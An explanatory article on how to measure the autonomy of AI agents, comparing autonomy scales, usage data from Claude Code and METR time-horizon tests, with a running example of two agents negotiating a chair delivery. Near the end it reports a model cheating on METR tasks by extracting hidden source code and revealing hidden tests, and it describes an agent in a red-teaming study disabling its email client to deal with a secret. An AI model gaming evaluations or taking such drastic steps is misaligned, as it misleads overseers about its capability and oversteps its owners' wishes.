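# How to measure the autonomy of current AI systems, and who controls a dialogue between two agents

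## What do autonomy and control mean when two language models talk?

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it is given. When developers run such a model in a loop, so that it can send messages or use software tools over several steps, they usually call the result an agent. The word has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares competing definitions, including two from leading developers that treat autonomy differently. OpenAI defines an agent by whether it accomplishes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines it by whether the model directs its own process and use of tools.

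Agents now deal with other agents as well as with people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists companies, including Walmart, that already delegate purchasing negotiations to agents. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models spent a week trading the real belongings of 69 employees. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without a person approving any of them. Such trades raise the questions of how autonomous each agent is and who or what determines the outcome of their conversation.

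### How the conversation runs

Suppose a furniture shop has ordered 200 chairs from a factory, and the two still have to agree on a delivery date. The shop wants the chairs on 10 March but can wait until 20 March, when its new branch opens. The factory prefers 30 March but can deliver as early as 14 March if it pays overtime. Each side sends an agent to negotiate, and neither agent knows the other side's limit. After eight messages, they agree on 18 March.

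The shop and the factory are the operators. Each picks a model and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. A surrounding program carries every message between the agents, decides whose turn it is and ends the exchange. It starts by giving one agent an opening message. That agent's model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the reply, and repeats until the reply is complete. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, and higher temperatures make it pick less likely ones more often. The program then copies the finished reply into the other agent's record of the conversation, and that agent's model generates its own reply in the same way.

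In most chat systems, the copied message goes in the slot meant for a human user, so each agent's record labels its own messages as the assistant's and the other agent's as the user's. This affects who controls the dialogue, because developers train models to do what users ask. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) includes a test in which the system prompt allowed only English and the user's message allowed only French. The model began in French and later drifted into English. When the languages were swapped, it obeyed the system prompt and ignored the user. Although this is only one pair of prompts, it shows that an operator's standing instructions do not automatically override the other agent's messages.

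Researchers set up these parts differently. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) staged debates in which both agents received the same general instruction plus a viewpoint to defend. Each debate opened with a neutral remark on the topic, sent as the first user message, and the program stopped it after 20 turns. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact in a Multi-Agentic Setup*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler setup with no system prompts. A program passed text files between the two models, starting from one seed sentence, with a cap of 50 tokens per message and 25 turns per conversation.

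The rule for ending a dialogue can give one party an advantage. Liang and Xu ended a negotiation when one agent accepted or after ten rounds, and both sides got zero if they made no deal. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), a separate model classes each of the buyer's replies as accept, reject or continue, so it could end the talk by misreading a reply. The program in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law* (2026) asks one of the two agents at every turn whether it wants to continue. Both agents in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) receive a system prompt stating that neither can end the interaction alone and that it will end without warning. If only the shop's agent could leave the talk about the chairs, the factory's agent would be bargaining under a threat that it could not make itself.

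### What could have produced 18 March

The shop's agent may have pressed hard, or the factory's agent may have given way too easily. The date may also have resulted from how the two agents interacted, or from habits the models learned in training. The operators' instructions, the program's order of turns, the opening message, and the random sampling of each word could also have affected it. Experiments have found some evidence for most of these influences.

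Swapping one agent's model changes the price. Anthropic ran its market four times, and in two of the runs each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, a small one. A broken folding bike went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller. Over the 161 items that sold at least twice, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. But Opus and Haiku differ because Anthropic built and trained them differently, so an effect credited to the agent can also be credited to its training.

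Liang and Xu's experiment helps show how training affects a dialogue between agents. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, using nine models from three companies, bargained over a quantity and a payment. When both agents were copies of one model, so that neither side had the better negotiator, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models, under the same prompts. The Qwen models ranged from 53% to 91%, so a company's average may not describe each of its models well. Liang and Xu interpret these shares as behaviour under their particular prompts, which differed between buyer and seller, rather than as a bias built into the models.

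Some of the result seems to belong to the pair. In the Claude market an Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer got $24.18 on average, while deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63. (These look like plain averages over different goods, so the comparison is rough.)

The two studies found different effects from operators' instructions, probably because the instructions were of different kinds. Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for its patience, which set how much of a deal's value survived each further round. That number accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether its goods sold or at what price. Patience changed the payoffs, and both agents knew both numbers, whereas the instruction to be aggressive concerned the agent's manner. Aggressive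 sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. The 90% also depends on the range that Liang and Xu chose, from 0.4 to 0.9. If every operator had picked 0.9, patience would have explained none of the variation. In the chairs example, putting "no later than 20 March" in the system prompt would probably affect the outcome more than "be tough".

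The surrounding program can also steer the dialogue. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (2026), a program rewrites the agents' prompts during the dialogue without changing the models themselves. It can change, for example, how heavily each agent relies on what the two have already said. Someone who read only the messages would struggle to distinguish this from two agents developing their views.

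The opening message seems to have less influence, at least in these experiments. Maiti and colleagues started 50 conversations from 50 seed sentences, taken from novels, news, encyclopedia entries, scientific papers and a chatbot. Of these conversations, 35 fell into repetition, including some from every kind of source. In Liang and Xu's study, negotiations averaged 2.97 rounds when the buyer proposed first and 2.99 when the seller did. Neither study tested an opening message that takes a disputed point for granted, such as one in which the factory treats 30 March as already settled.

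The remaining explanation is luck. Liang and Xu ran each condition 15 times per model at a temperature of 1.0, and Anthropic ran both versions of its market twice, because one conversation isn't enough to tell whether an agent steered the outcome or it happened by chance. If 15 repeats of the conversation about the chairs gave dates spread evenly from 14 to 20 March, chance would be enough to explain the 18th.

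Most of this evidence is about influence, meaning that changing one factor shifts the outcome. Control is a stronger claim. It means, roughly, that a party could have steered the conversation to any possible outcome it chose, and a shift in the average price does not establish that.

### Four things called autonomy

Granted autonomy is what an agent may do without a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision, since a developer can make even a very capable agent ask before every step. Exercised autonomy is how much an agent in use actually does without a person stepping in. Capability for autonomy is how long or hard a task the agent can complete without help in tests.

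The last two can differ widely. In a passage quoted by the website Ftrain, Anthropic compared two figures from early 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Claude could manage tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, 99.9% of uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's is the time a person would need, while the other is the time the agent ran, with users free to interrupt. Exercised autonomy can also change when the model doesn't. The longest stretches became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suspected this was because the user base had grown larger and more varied, and because people had returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

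Self-determination is more abstract. It is the degree to which a system's next state depends on its own past rather than its environment. Researchers have proposed several methods for calculating it from behaviour, and these methods do not all agree.

One agent can score high on some of these and low on others. Suppose the factory gives its agent a lot of granted autonomy by letting it commit to any date from 14 March on, but the sales manager watches the exchange and rewrites every other message, so the agent exercises little of that autonomy. The model has high capability, since it handles long tasks in tests, but low self-determination in this conversation, since each date it proposes is the shop's last date plus one day.

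Suppose we replace the shop's agent with a rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to the shop's limit at each offer. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, uses rules of this sort for comparison. The rule opens with 10 March, then offers the 13th and then about the 15th, whatever the factory writes. Its offers depend only on its own earlier offers, so it scores near the top on self-determination, but it could not do anything else if asked. Hardly anyone would call it autonomous in the everyday sense, which is why we should be careful with the formal sense.

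Dialogue also complicates granted autonomy. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, and its autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to work without that user's involvement. If the shop's agent writes first and asks for a date, it becomes the user of the factory's agent, and every later message from the shop arguably counts as user involvement. By this definition, the factory's agent could have no human supervision and still have little autonomy, because its user keeps sending it messages.

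### Information in bits

Claims about who depends on whom become easier to check once they have numbers, and information theory supplies the usual ones. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none.

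Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing on learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Let somebody toss a fair coin and call out the result to two clerks in separate rooms, who both write it down. Reading the first clerk's note removes all doubt about the second's, so the notes share 1 bit. If the second clerk mishears one toss in ten, they share about 0.53 bits.

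Neither clerk influenced the other, of course. Both notes come from the coin. Conditional mutual information deals with this by asking how much Y tells about X to someone who already knows a third thing, Z:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z).

Someone who saw the coin learns nothing more about the second note by reading the first, so the 1 bit falls to 0. Two agents can be in the same position as the clerks. If the shop and the factory use copies of one model that tends to propose dates in the middle of the month, their proposals will be similar before either has answered the other.

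Conditioning can also increase the information one variable gives about another. Suppose each clerk tosses a fair coin, and a bell rings only if the two coins match. Either coin alone gives 0 bits of information about whether the bell rings, but it gives 1 bit to someone who already knows the other coin. That bit belongs to the pair, and no fact about the coins assigns it to one clerk or the other. Any method of dividing credit for a joint decision therefore needs a convention for cases like this, and different conventions will give different answers.

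### Each speaker is the other's environment

A measure of one agent's independence has to separate the agent's own contribution from the effects of its surroundings. In a dialogue, the surroundings are mostly another agent, which reacts to what the first one says. Suppose the factory switches to a tougher model. The shop's agent then receives different messages and sends different replies, which change what the tougher model has to answer. After a few turns, the conversation may have little in common with the one the old model would have had, and some of the new model's apparent firmness comes from the shop's agent backing down early.

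One remedy is to hold the other speaker fixed. *TERMS-Bench* tests every agent against the same simulated counterpart, which has six families of behaviour. Each agent plays both buyer and seller, and opens half the time, across 1,800 episodes. The random draws are the same for every agent, so the comparison between them is fair. It is less certain that a score earned against the simulation carries over to a live partner, because partners and roles seem to matter a lot. In Liang and Xu's experiment, Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, although it was highly capable by other measures.

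Ko and Geiping had both speakers generate their replies live. They first had each model debate a copy of itself (self-play) and recorded its final position. Then they paired it with a different model and measured how far its final position shifted from the one it reached in self-play. The comparison shows the effect of changing the partner, but it cannot show what a model would do without one, because in self-play each copy is already responding to the other.

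## How much freedom to act is an agent given?

Granted autonomy is the easiest of the four kinds of autonomy to determine, because an operator sets it before the agents exchange any messages and a tougher partner can't change it. Most attempts to rate it use levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank made for the remote control of undersea machines, and to the later levels of driving automation. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues for AI agents.

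### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues rank agents by what remains for the user to do. In their example, only the agent's design changes from level to level. The model, its tools, the computer it runs on and the user's request stay the same. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At L1 the user is an operator. The user plans the work, for instance by deciding to read reports before looking at any data. The agent helps by suggesting search terms when the user opens a browser, summarising reports on request and completing lines of code. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the datasets, and the user can take over the agent's tasks at any time.

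At L3 the user becomes a consultant, who can comment and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. The agent does most of the planning and the work. If the user asks to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent removes the analysis from its plan. At L4 the user is an approver and hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a password or sign-off. An L4 agent picks a format for the report and asks the user to approve it, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At L5 the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch but otherwise just receives the finished report.

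The same model and tools appear at all five levels, which supports the claim by Feng and colleagues that autonomy is a design choice. A weak agent can also have a high level of autonomy, such as one that can only call a calculator but may run all day without supervision.

This seems right about permission but is less convincing about the top of the scale, because an L5 agent is also supposed to work around every obstacle until it finishes. A developer can take away a weak agent's means of asking for help, but the agent will then fail when it meets an obstacle it can't work around.

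The same difficulty affects the test that Feng and colleagues propose. An agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and it counts as L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reaches the threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. But two agents with identical permissions could get different levels because one has a better model, and raising the threshold from 60% to 90% could lower an agent's level even if its design stayed the same. The proposal is an early sketch, and would need a way to separate help that the agent's design requires from help that its mistakes require.

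### Knowing when to hand over

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels of vehicle autonomy to artificial agents in general. At L0, a factory arm repeats fixed motions even when the part is missing. An L1 grammar checker suggests corrections for a person to accept. An L2 robot vacuum cleans a room by itself but needs help with new obstacles. An L3 surgical robot stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. An L4 warehouse robot works continuously inside a fenced site, where supervisors can override it. At L5, a digital agronomist runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest without needing human oversight.

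The level numbers look much like those of Feng and colleagues, but the step from L2 to L3 is of a different kind. An L3 agent has to recognise when it should give control back to a person, and an operator can't give it that ability by changing a setting.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can have broad permission to act but little of this ability. The study gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory and a shared chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. The agents could run any command on their own virtual machines, use their tools without restriction and rewrite their own operating instructions. Shapira and colleagues nevertheless placed them at only L2 on the scale of Mirsky, a co-author of the paper. The agents sent emails and managed files by themselves, but they could not reliably recognise when a task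 was beyond them or when to defer to their owners. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its email client without properly checking that the secret was gone.

The same agents would probably be near L4 on the user-role scale, since they answered routine emails unprompted and referred suspicious ones to their owners.

They also left much of their freedom unused. Every 30 minutes, a background check-in gave each agent a chance to pursue a goal without being asked, but the agents rarely did so. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, although Shapira and colleagues saw no change after repairing it. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) reasonably criticises the user-role levels for covering the design of an interface for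 particular tasks and leaving out sustained, self-directed behaviour. Measuring how long agents in use work without people requires usage data.

### Rating permission and capability separately

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate each system's permission and capability separately. The permission scale starts at A1, where an agent performs a single task when a person calls it. An A2 agent only advises. At A3 it acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse its actions or some other safeguard. At A4 it pursues a goal within fixed limits without anyone approving individual steps, and at A5 it runs operations under policies the organisation authorised beforehand. The capability scale runs from C1, a model or tool that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run whole operations by itself.

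Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which limits how much permission it can get. A C3 system can get at most A3. Reviewers then lower the permission level until they find the risk acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system.

Zheng and colleagues, who work at ExxonMobil, describe two of the company's systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. They rate its capability C4 but limit its permission to A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has a capability of C3 but is limited to giving advice (A2), because engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well.

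The data-repair system also shows why rating agents one by one can mislead. Each of its sub-agents is only C3, but a supervising agent chains them together to find a gap, diagnose the cause and start the repair, so the system as a whole is C4. These agents all work for one owner, but the shop's and the factory's agents have no common owner who could set a permission level for the pair.

Feng and colleagues explicitly separate capability from authority, so Zheng and colleagues' complaint that the two are often confused in earlier scales seems unfair to them. Zheng and colleagues also object, with better reason, that the user-role scale includes no procedure for rating capability or weighing the consequences of a level.

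Zheng and colleagues' ceiling can also be too strict. The fixed concession rule from the chairs example would be C1 at best, so a person would have to trigger every offer. Yet the shop could safely leave the rule running, because it can never go past 20 March. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with a strict ceiling. They have also not yet examined how much ratings would vary between reviewers.

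### Reading autonomy from the code

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspect the program that runs the agents instead of relying on a developer's description. They grade five attributes, two about the agent's possible impact and three about oversight, as lower, middle or higher autonomy.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Preset tools | Any code the agent writes |
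| Environment (impact) | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host machine | Access to the internet and the host machine |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed order of interaction | Flexible, with a cap | No cap |
| Human in the loop (oversight) | Agents always consult a person | Agents consult a person about stopping | Agents never consult a person |
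| Observability (oversight) | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A reader can identify many of these grades from a single setting in the code. AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of conversing agents, has a setting that controls whether an agent always asks for human input, asks only at termination, or never asks.

Three researchers graded the autonomy of ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight got the highest grade for actions, and seven got the highest grade for human involvement because they never consult a person. GPT-Academic got the highest grade for actions, environment and orchestration but the lowest for human involvement, because it always consults its user. A single overall level would not show this difference.

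Cihon and colleagues measured how well the raters agreed with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate that chance alone would produce. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It came to 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions. If chance would produce agreement half the time, those values would mean that raters agreed 82% and 65% of the time. The low figure for actions is a concern, since what an agent can do is probably the first thing an inspector wants to know. Developers often add their own tools or a second framework, and this makes the code harder to judge.

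Reading an agent's code takes little effort, and the agent can't do damage because it isn't running. But this also means an inspector can't see how the agent adapts to replies or how its actions change the situation it faces next. Even the setting for human input is ambiguous. An agent that asks a person after trying several searches is very different from one that asks before every mouse click, and an agent may consult a person while its sub-agents work unattended.

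A dialogue makes these gaps larger. The inspection covers the order and maximum number of turns, but Cihon and colleagues leave other aspects of the interaction between agents for later work. Someone who read the code behind the conversation about the chairs could find out whether the factory's agent may commit to a date without involving a person, but not that it gives way whenever the shop's agent repeats a demand.

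### What a single level hides

All these scales rank agents, but the size of the steps between levels is unknown. Suppose one company runs two agents at L3 and another runs one at L1 and one at L5. Both companies average 3, but if we called the top level 10 instead of 5, the order would stay the same and the second company's average would become 5.5. Average levels therefore mean very little. We can say that an L4 agent has more freedom than an L2 agent, but not that it has twice as much.

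One agent can also operate at several levels. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the user-role scale to 30 prominent agents and noted that most operate across a range. They used public information and developers' comments but ran no experiments. Chat assistants ranged from L1 to L3, and agents that operate a web browser from L4 to L5. Business agents often ran at L3 to L5 once deployed, although their customers had closely directed the design stage. ChatGPT Agent alone covered L2 to L4, partly because it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout.

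The level can even vary from case to case. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. If the system's confidence falls below a threshold, an expert reviews the document first (L4). Otherwise, the system sends it without review (L5).

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sensibly recommends setting autonomy separately for each class of task. Safin and Balta also rate what an agent can do, and they distinguish changes that are easy to reverse from those that are hard to undo. The shop's agent can easily take back a proposal of 12 March, but accepting 18 March may bind the shop. The shop could reasonably leave proposals to the agent and require a sign-off on the final date.

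### When the supervisor is another agent

Defining the user as whoever makes the first request works well for a chain of delegation. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent, which makes the chatbot the specialist's user. If the specialist asks a question back, it does not become the chatbot's user, because it did not make the first request.

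This works poorly for a negotiation. Either agent can refuse any date, so each is in practice the other's approver, regardless of which wrote first. The scale has no way to record this mutual approval, and it treats approval from a rival like approval from a person who wants the job done well. Mirsky goes further and assumes that an agent shares its human teammates' objectives. That may be true of the shop and its own agent, but it is clearly not true of a buyer and a seller.

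What an agent's level predicts also depends on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues expect a group of agents all at L1 to wait for one another's orders, and a group all at L5 to communicate very little. The agents in Anthropic's market closed their deals without human approval, but they had to communicate with each other to do it. Rating them with people as the users would have led to the wrong prediction, that they would communicate very little.

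Other writers define autonomy only in relation to people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an agent acts without human intervention. For Safin and Balta, replacing a person with a sub-agent raises the whole system's autonomy, even if another agent closely directs the sub-agent. The human-only definition is probably better for deciding who is accountable. The wider definition is more useful for asking who steers a dialogue, because it at least covers an agent's possible dependence on its partner. An operator would do best to report the two measures separately.

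### Rating the buyer's agent

Suppose the shop's system prompt lets its agent accept any date up to 20 March. The agent should message the manager if the factory insists on a later date or adds a condition that the prompt doesn't cover. The factory's agent offers 150 chairs on 18 March and the other 50 "as soon as possible", and the shop's agent accepts without messaging the manager.

If the manager counts as the user, the agent is at L4 on the user-role scale, because it is supposed to contact the manager only when it meets a problem. It is only at L2 on the other scale, because it tends to miss such problems. Changing the model or the permissions can change one rating without changing the other.

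| The shop's agent | User-role level (Feng and colleagues) | Autonomy level (Mirsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Can ask the manager, but often misses when it should | L4 | L2 |
| Same permissions, with a better model that reliably asks | L4 | L3 |
| Original model, with no way to ask and only an off-switch for the manager | L5 | L2 |

Using a better model raises the agent's level only on Mirsky's scale, because the shop hasn't given the agent any more freedom to act. Preventing the agent from consulting the manager raises only its user-role level. The agent is no better at spotting a bad offer, and it can no longer ask anyone about one.

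## How long and how well do agents work without people?

An agent's permissions limit how far it can act alone but don't show how far it actually gets. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studies this using two sets of usage data, which have different gaps.

One set of data comes from Claude Code. Anthropic makes this product, so it can follow a session from start to finish and see when the user steps in. But it is a single product, and people use it overwhelmingly for programming, where they can test an agent's output before relying on it. The other set comes from Anthropic's public API, through which thousands of customers run Claude inside their own software. It covers many more kinds of work, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next, so it studied single tool calls, such as running a piece of code or sending an email. It couldn't see how these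 calls added up to longer stretches of work, or whether anyone on the customer's side checked the result.

### The length of a turn

In Claude Code, a turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and over several months it stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly steady. But the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

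The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that existing models could already do more alone than people let them. It suggests that heavy users came to trust the product and gave it more ambitious work, while the product itself improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. (Claude judged which tasks were hard and which attempts had succeeded.)

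Turn length is a flawed measure of autonomy, and Anthropic itself lists several of the flaws. A faster model does the same work in a shorter turn, and one setting makes Claude Opus 4.6 generate text 2.5 times as fast. Splitting a job among sub-agents also shortens the turn, while harder tasks lengthen it. If a job takes 40 minutes this month and 20 minutes on next month's model, the turn length halves even though the agent worked just as independently.

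The total for independent work also includes wasted time. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and the total includes the minutes before each of those interruptions.

Questions shorten an agent's turns, because asking one ends the turn. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic can't say whether it asked at the right moments. On Mirsky's scale, recognising when to consult a person raises an agent's level. An agent that never asked anything would probably have longer turns, but few operators would want it.

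The trend is confined to the longest turns, which make up a thousandth of usage, and the typical user saw almost no change. Anthropic argues that these turns are the best guide to where autonomy is heading, which may be right.

### Why approvals and interruptions both rise

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead let it act without asking, which Anthropic calls full auto-approve. Users with fewer than 50 sessions do this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

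These two trends are compatible because users can supervise an agent either before it acts or while it works. Suppose Claude is about to overwrite the wrong file. A user who reviews each action can refuse this one beforehand, and so has little reason to interrupt. A user who has switched approvals off has to notice the mistake and stop Claude while it works. The second user grants more autonomy and interrupts more often, but may be supervising just as closely. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

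Some of the change may come from which users stayed. The data on approvals cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to switch off approvals from the start.

The API data show a similar pattern. Claude estimated that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which would explain some of the difference.

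### Claude as the judge

To compare autonomy across many kinds of work, Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from the API for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. A higher autonomy score meant that the agent seemed to be operating more independently and relying less on explicit human instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy, and fetching patients' medical records on request averaged 3.2.

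Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each point on the scale because it wanted Claude to consider circumstances that nobody had anticipated. It treats the scores as useful for comparing actions. It's therefore reasonable to conclude that the trading agents looked more independent than the record-fetching ones, but not that they were more than twice as independent.

More seriously, Claude was rating agents that also ran on Claude. If the model tends to treat its own choices as what the user wanted, it could score the agents too low. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented it from reading the underlying conversations. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. The "trades" may never have reached a market, and Anthropic believes many apparent data thefts were security tests.

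The manual checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it classed a call as having no person involved, but that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. This can happen when a conversation contains text that a person wrote but nobody is steering it, such as when an agent is moderating somebody's message. Anthropic's estimate that 73% of calls had a person in the loop is therefore probably too high.

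### How METR measures a time horizon

Usage data can't show how much an agent could do if people left it alone for longer. METR tests this directly. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent is predicted to complete successfully half the time.

METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful people's times becomes the task's length. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

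p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is then half an hour.

METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent runs for two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

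A long task also has to be one connected piece of work. Solving a thousand separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Likewise, an agent that orders chairs from a thousand factories isn't doing a long task, however many days it runs.

### Where the measure stops working

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, and it is running out of tasks that agents fail. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on only five of those and used estimates for the rest. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports this interval in *I underestimated AI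 capabilities (again)* and doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its current tasks.

Equal steps along the scale may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

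When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. The result changed greatly depending on how METR scored these attempts.

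| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. It's so high because discarding the cheating attempts left no data at all for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post, though METR says that the review was about confidentiality and didn't alter its conclusions.)

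Counting cheating as failure seems right for an operator deciding whether to leave an agent alone. If the shop's agent gets an early date by inventing a rival offer from another factory, the shop may not want the deal. But 11.3 hours could underestimate the model's capability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a new round of METR evaluations, published in November, with changed tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the round includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time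 horizon measured on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be a poor guide to how well models do other work.

### How large is the gap between capability and use?

Anthropic's comparison of METR's five hours with Claude Code's 42 minutes is only weak evidence that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. If Claude were seven times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person five hours would take it about 43 minutes, and the gap at the extreme would disappear. Operators might also have good reasons not to hand over tasks that the model fails half the time. The absence of jumps in Claude Code's working time when new models came out is better evidence, but it can't show how large the gap is.

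Figures from real work suggest that some of the gap comes from the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours. These are large improvements, but agents with a 16-hour horizon would be expected to succeed on more than 46% of three-hour tasks. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

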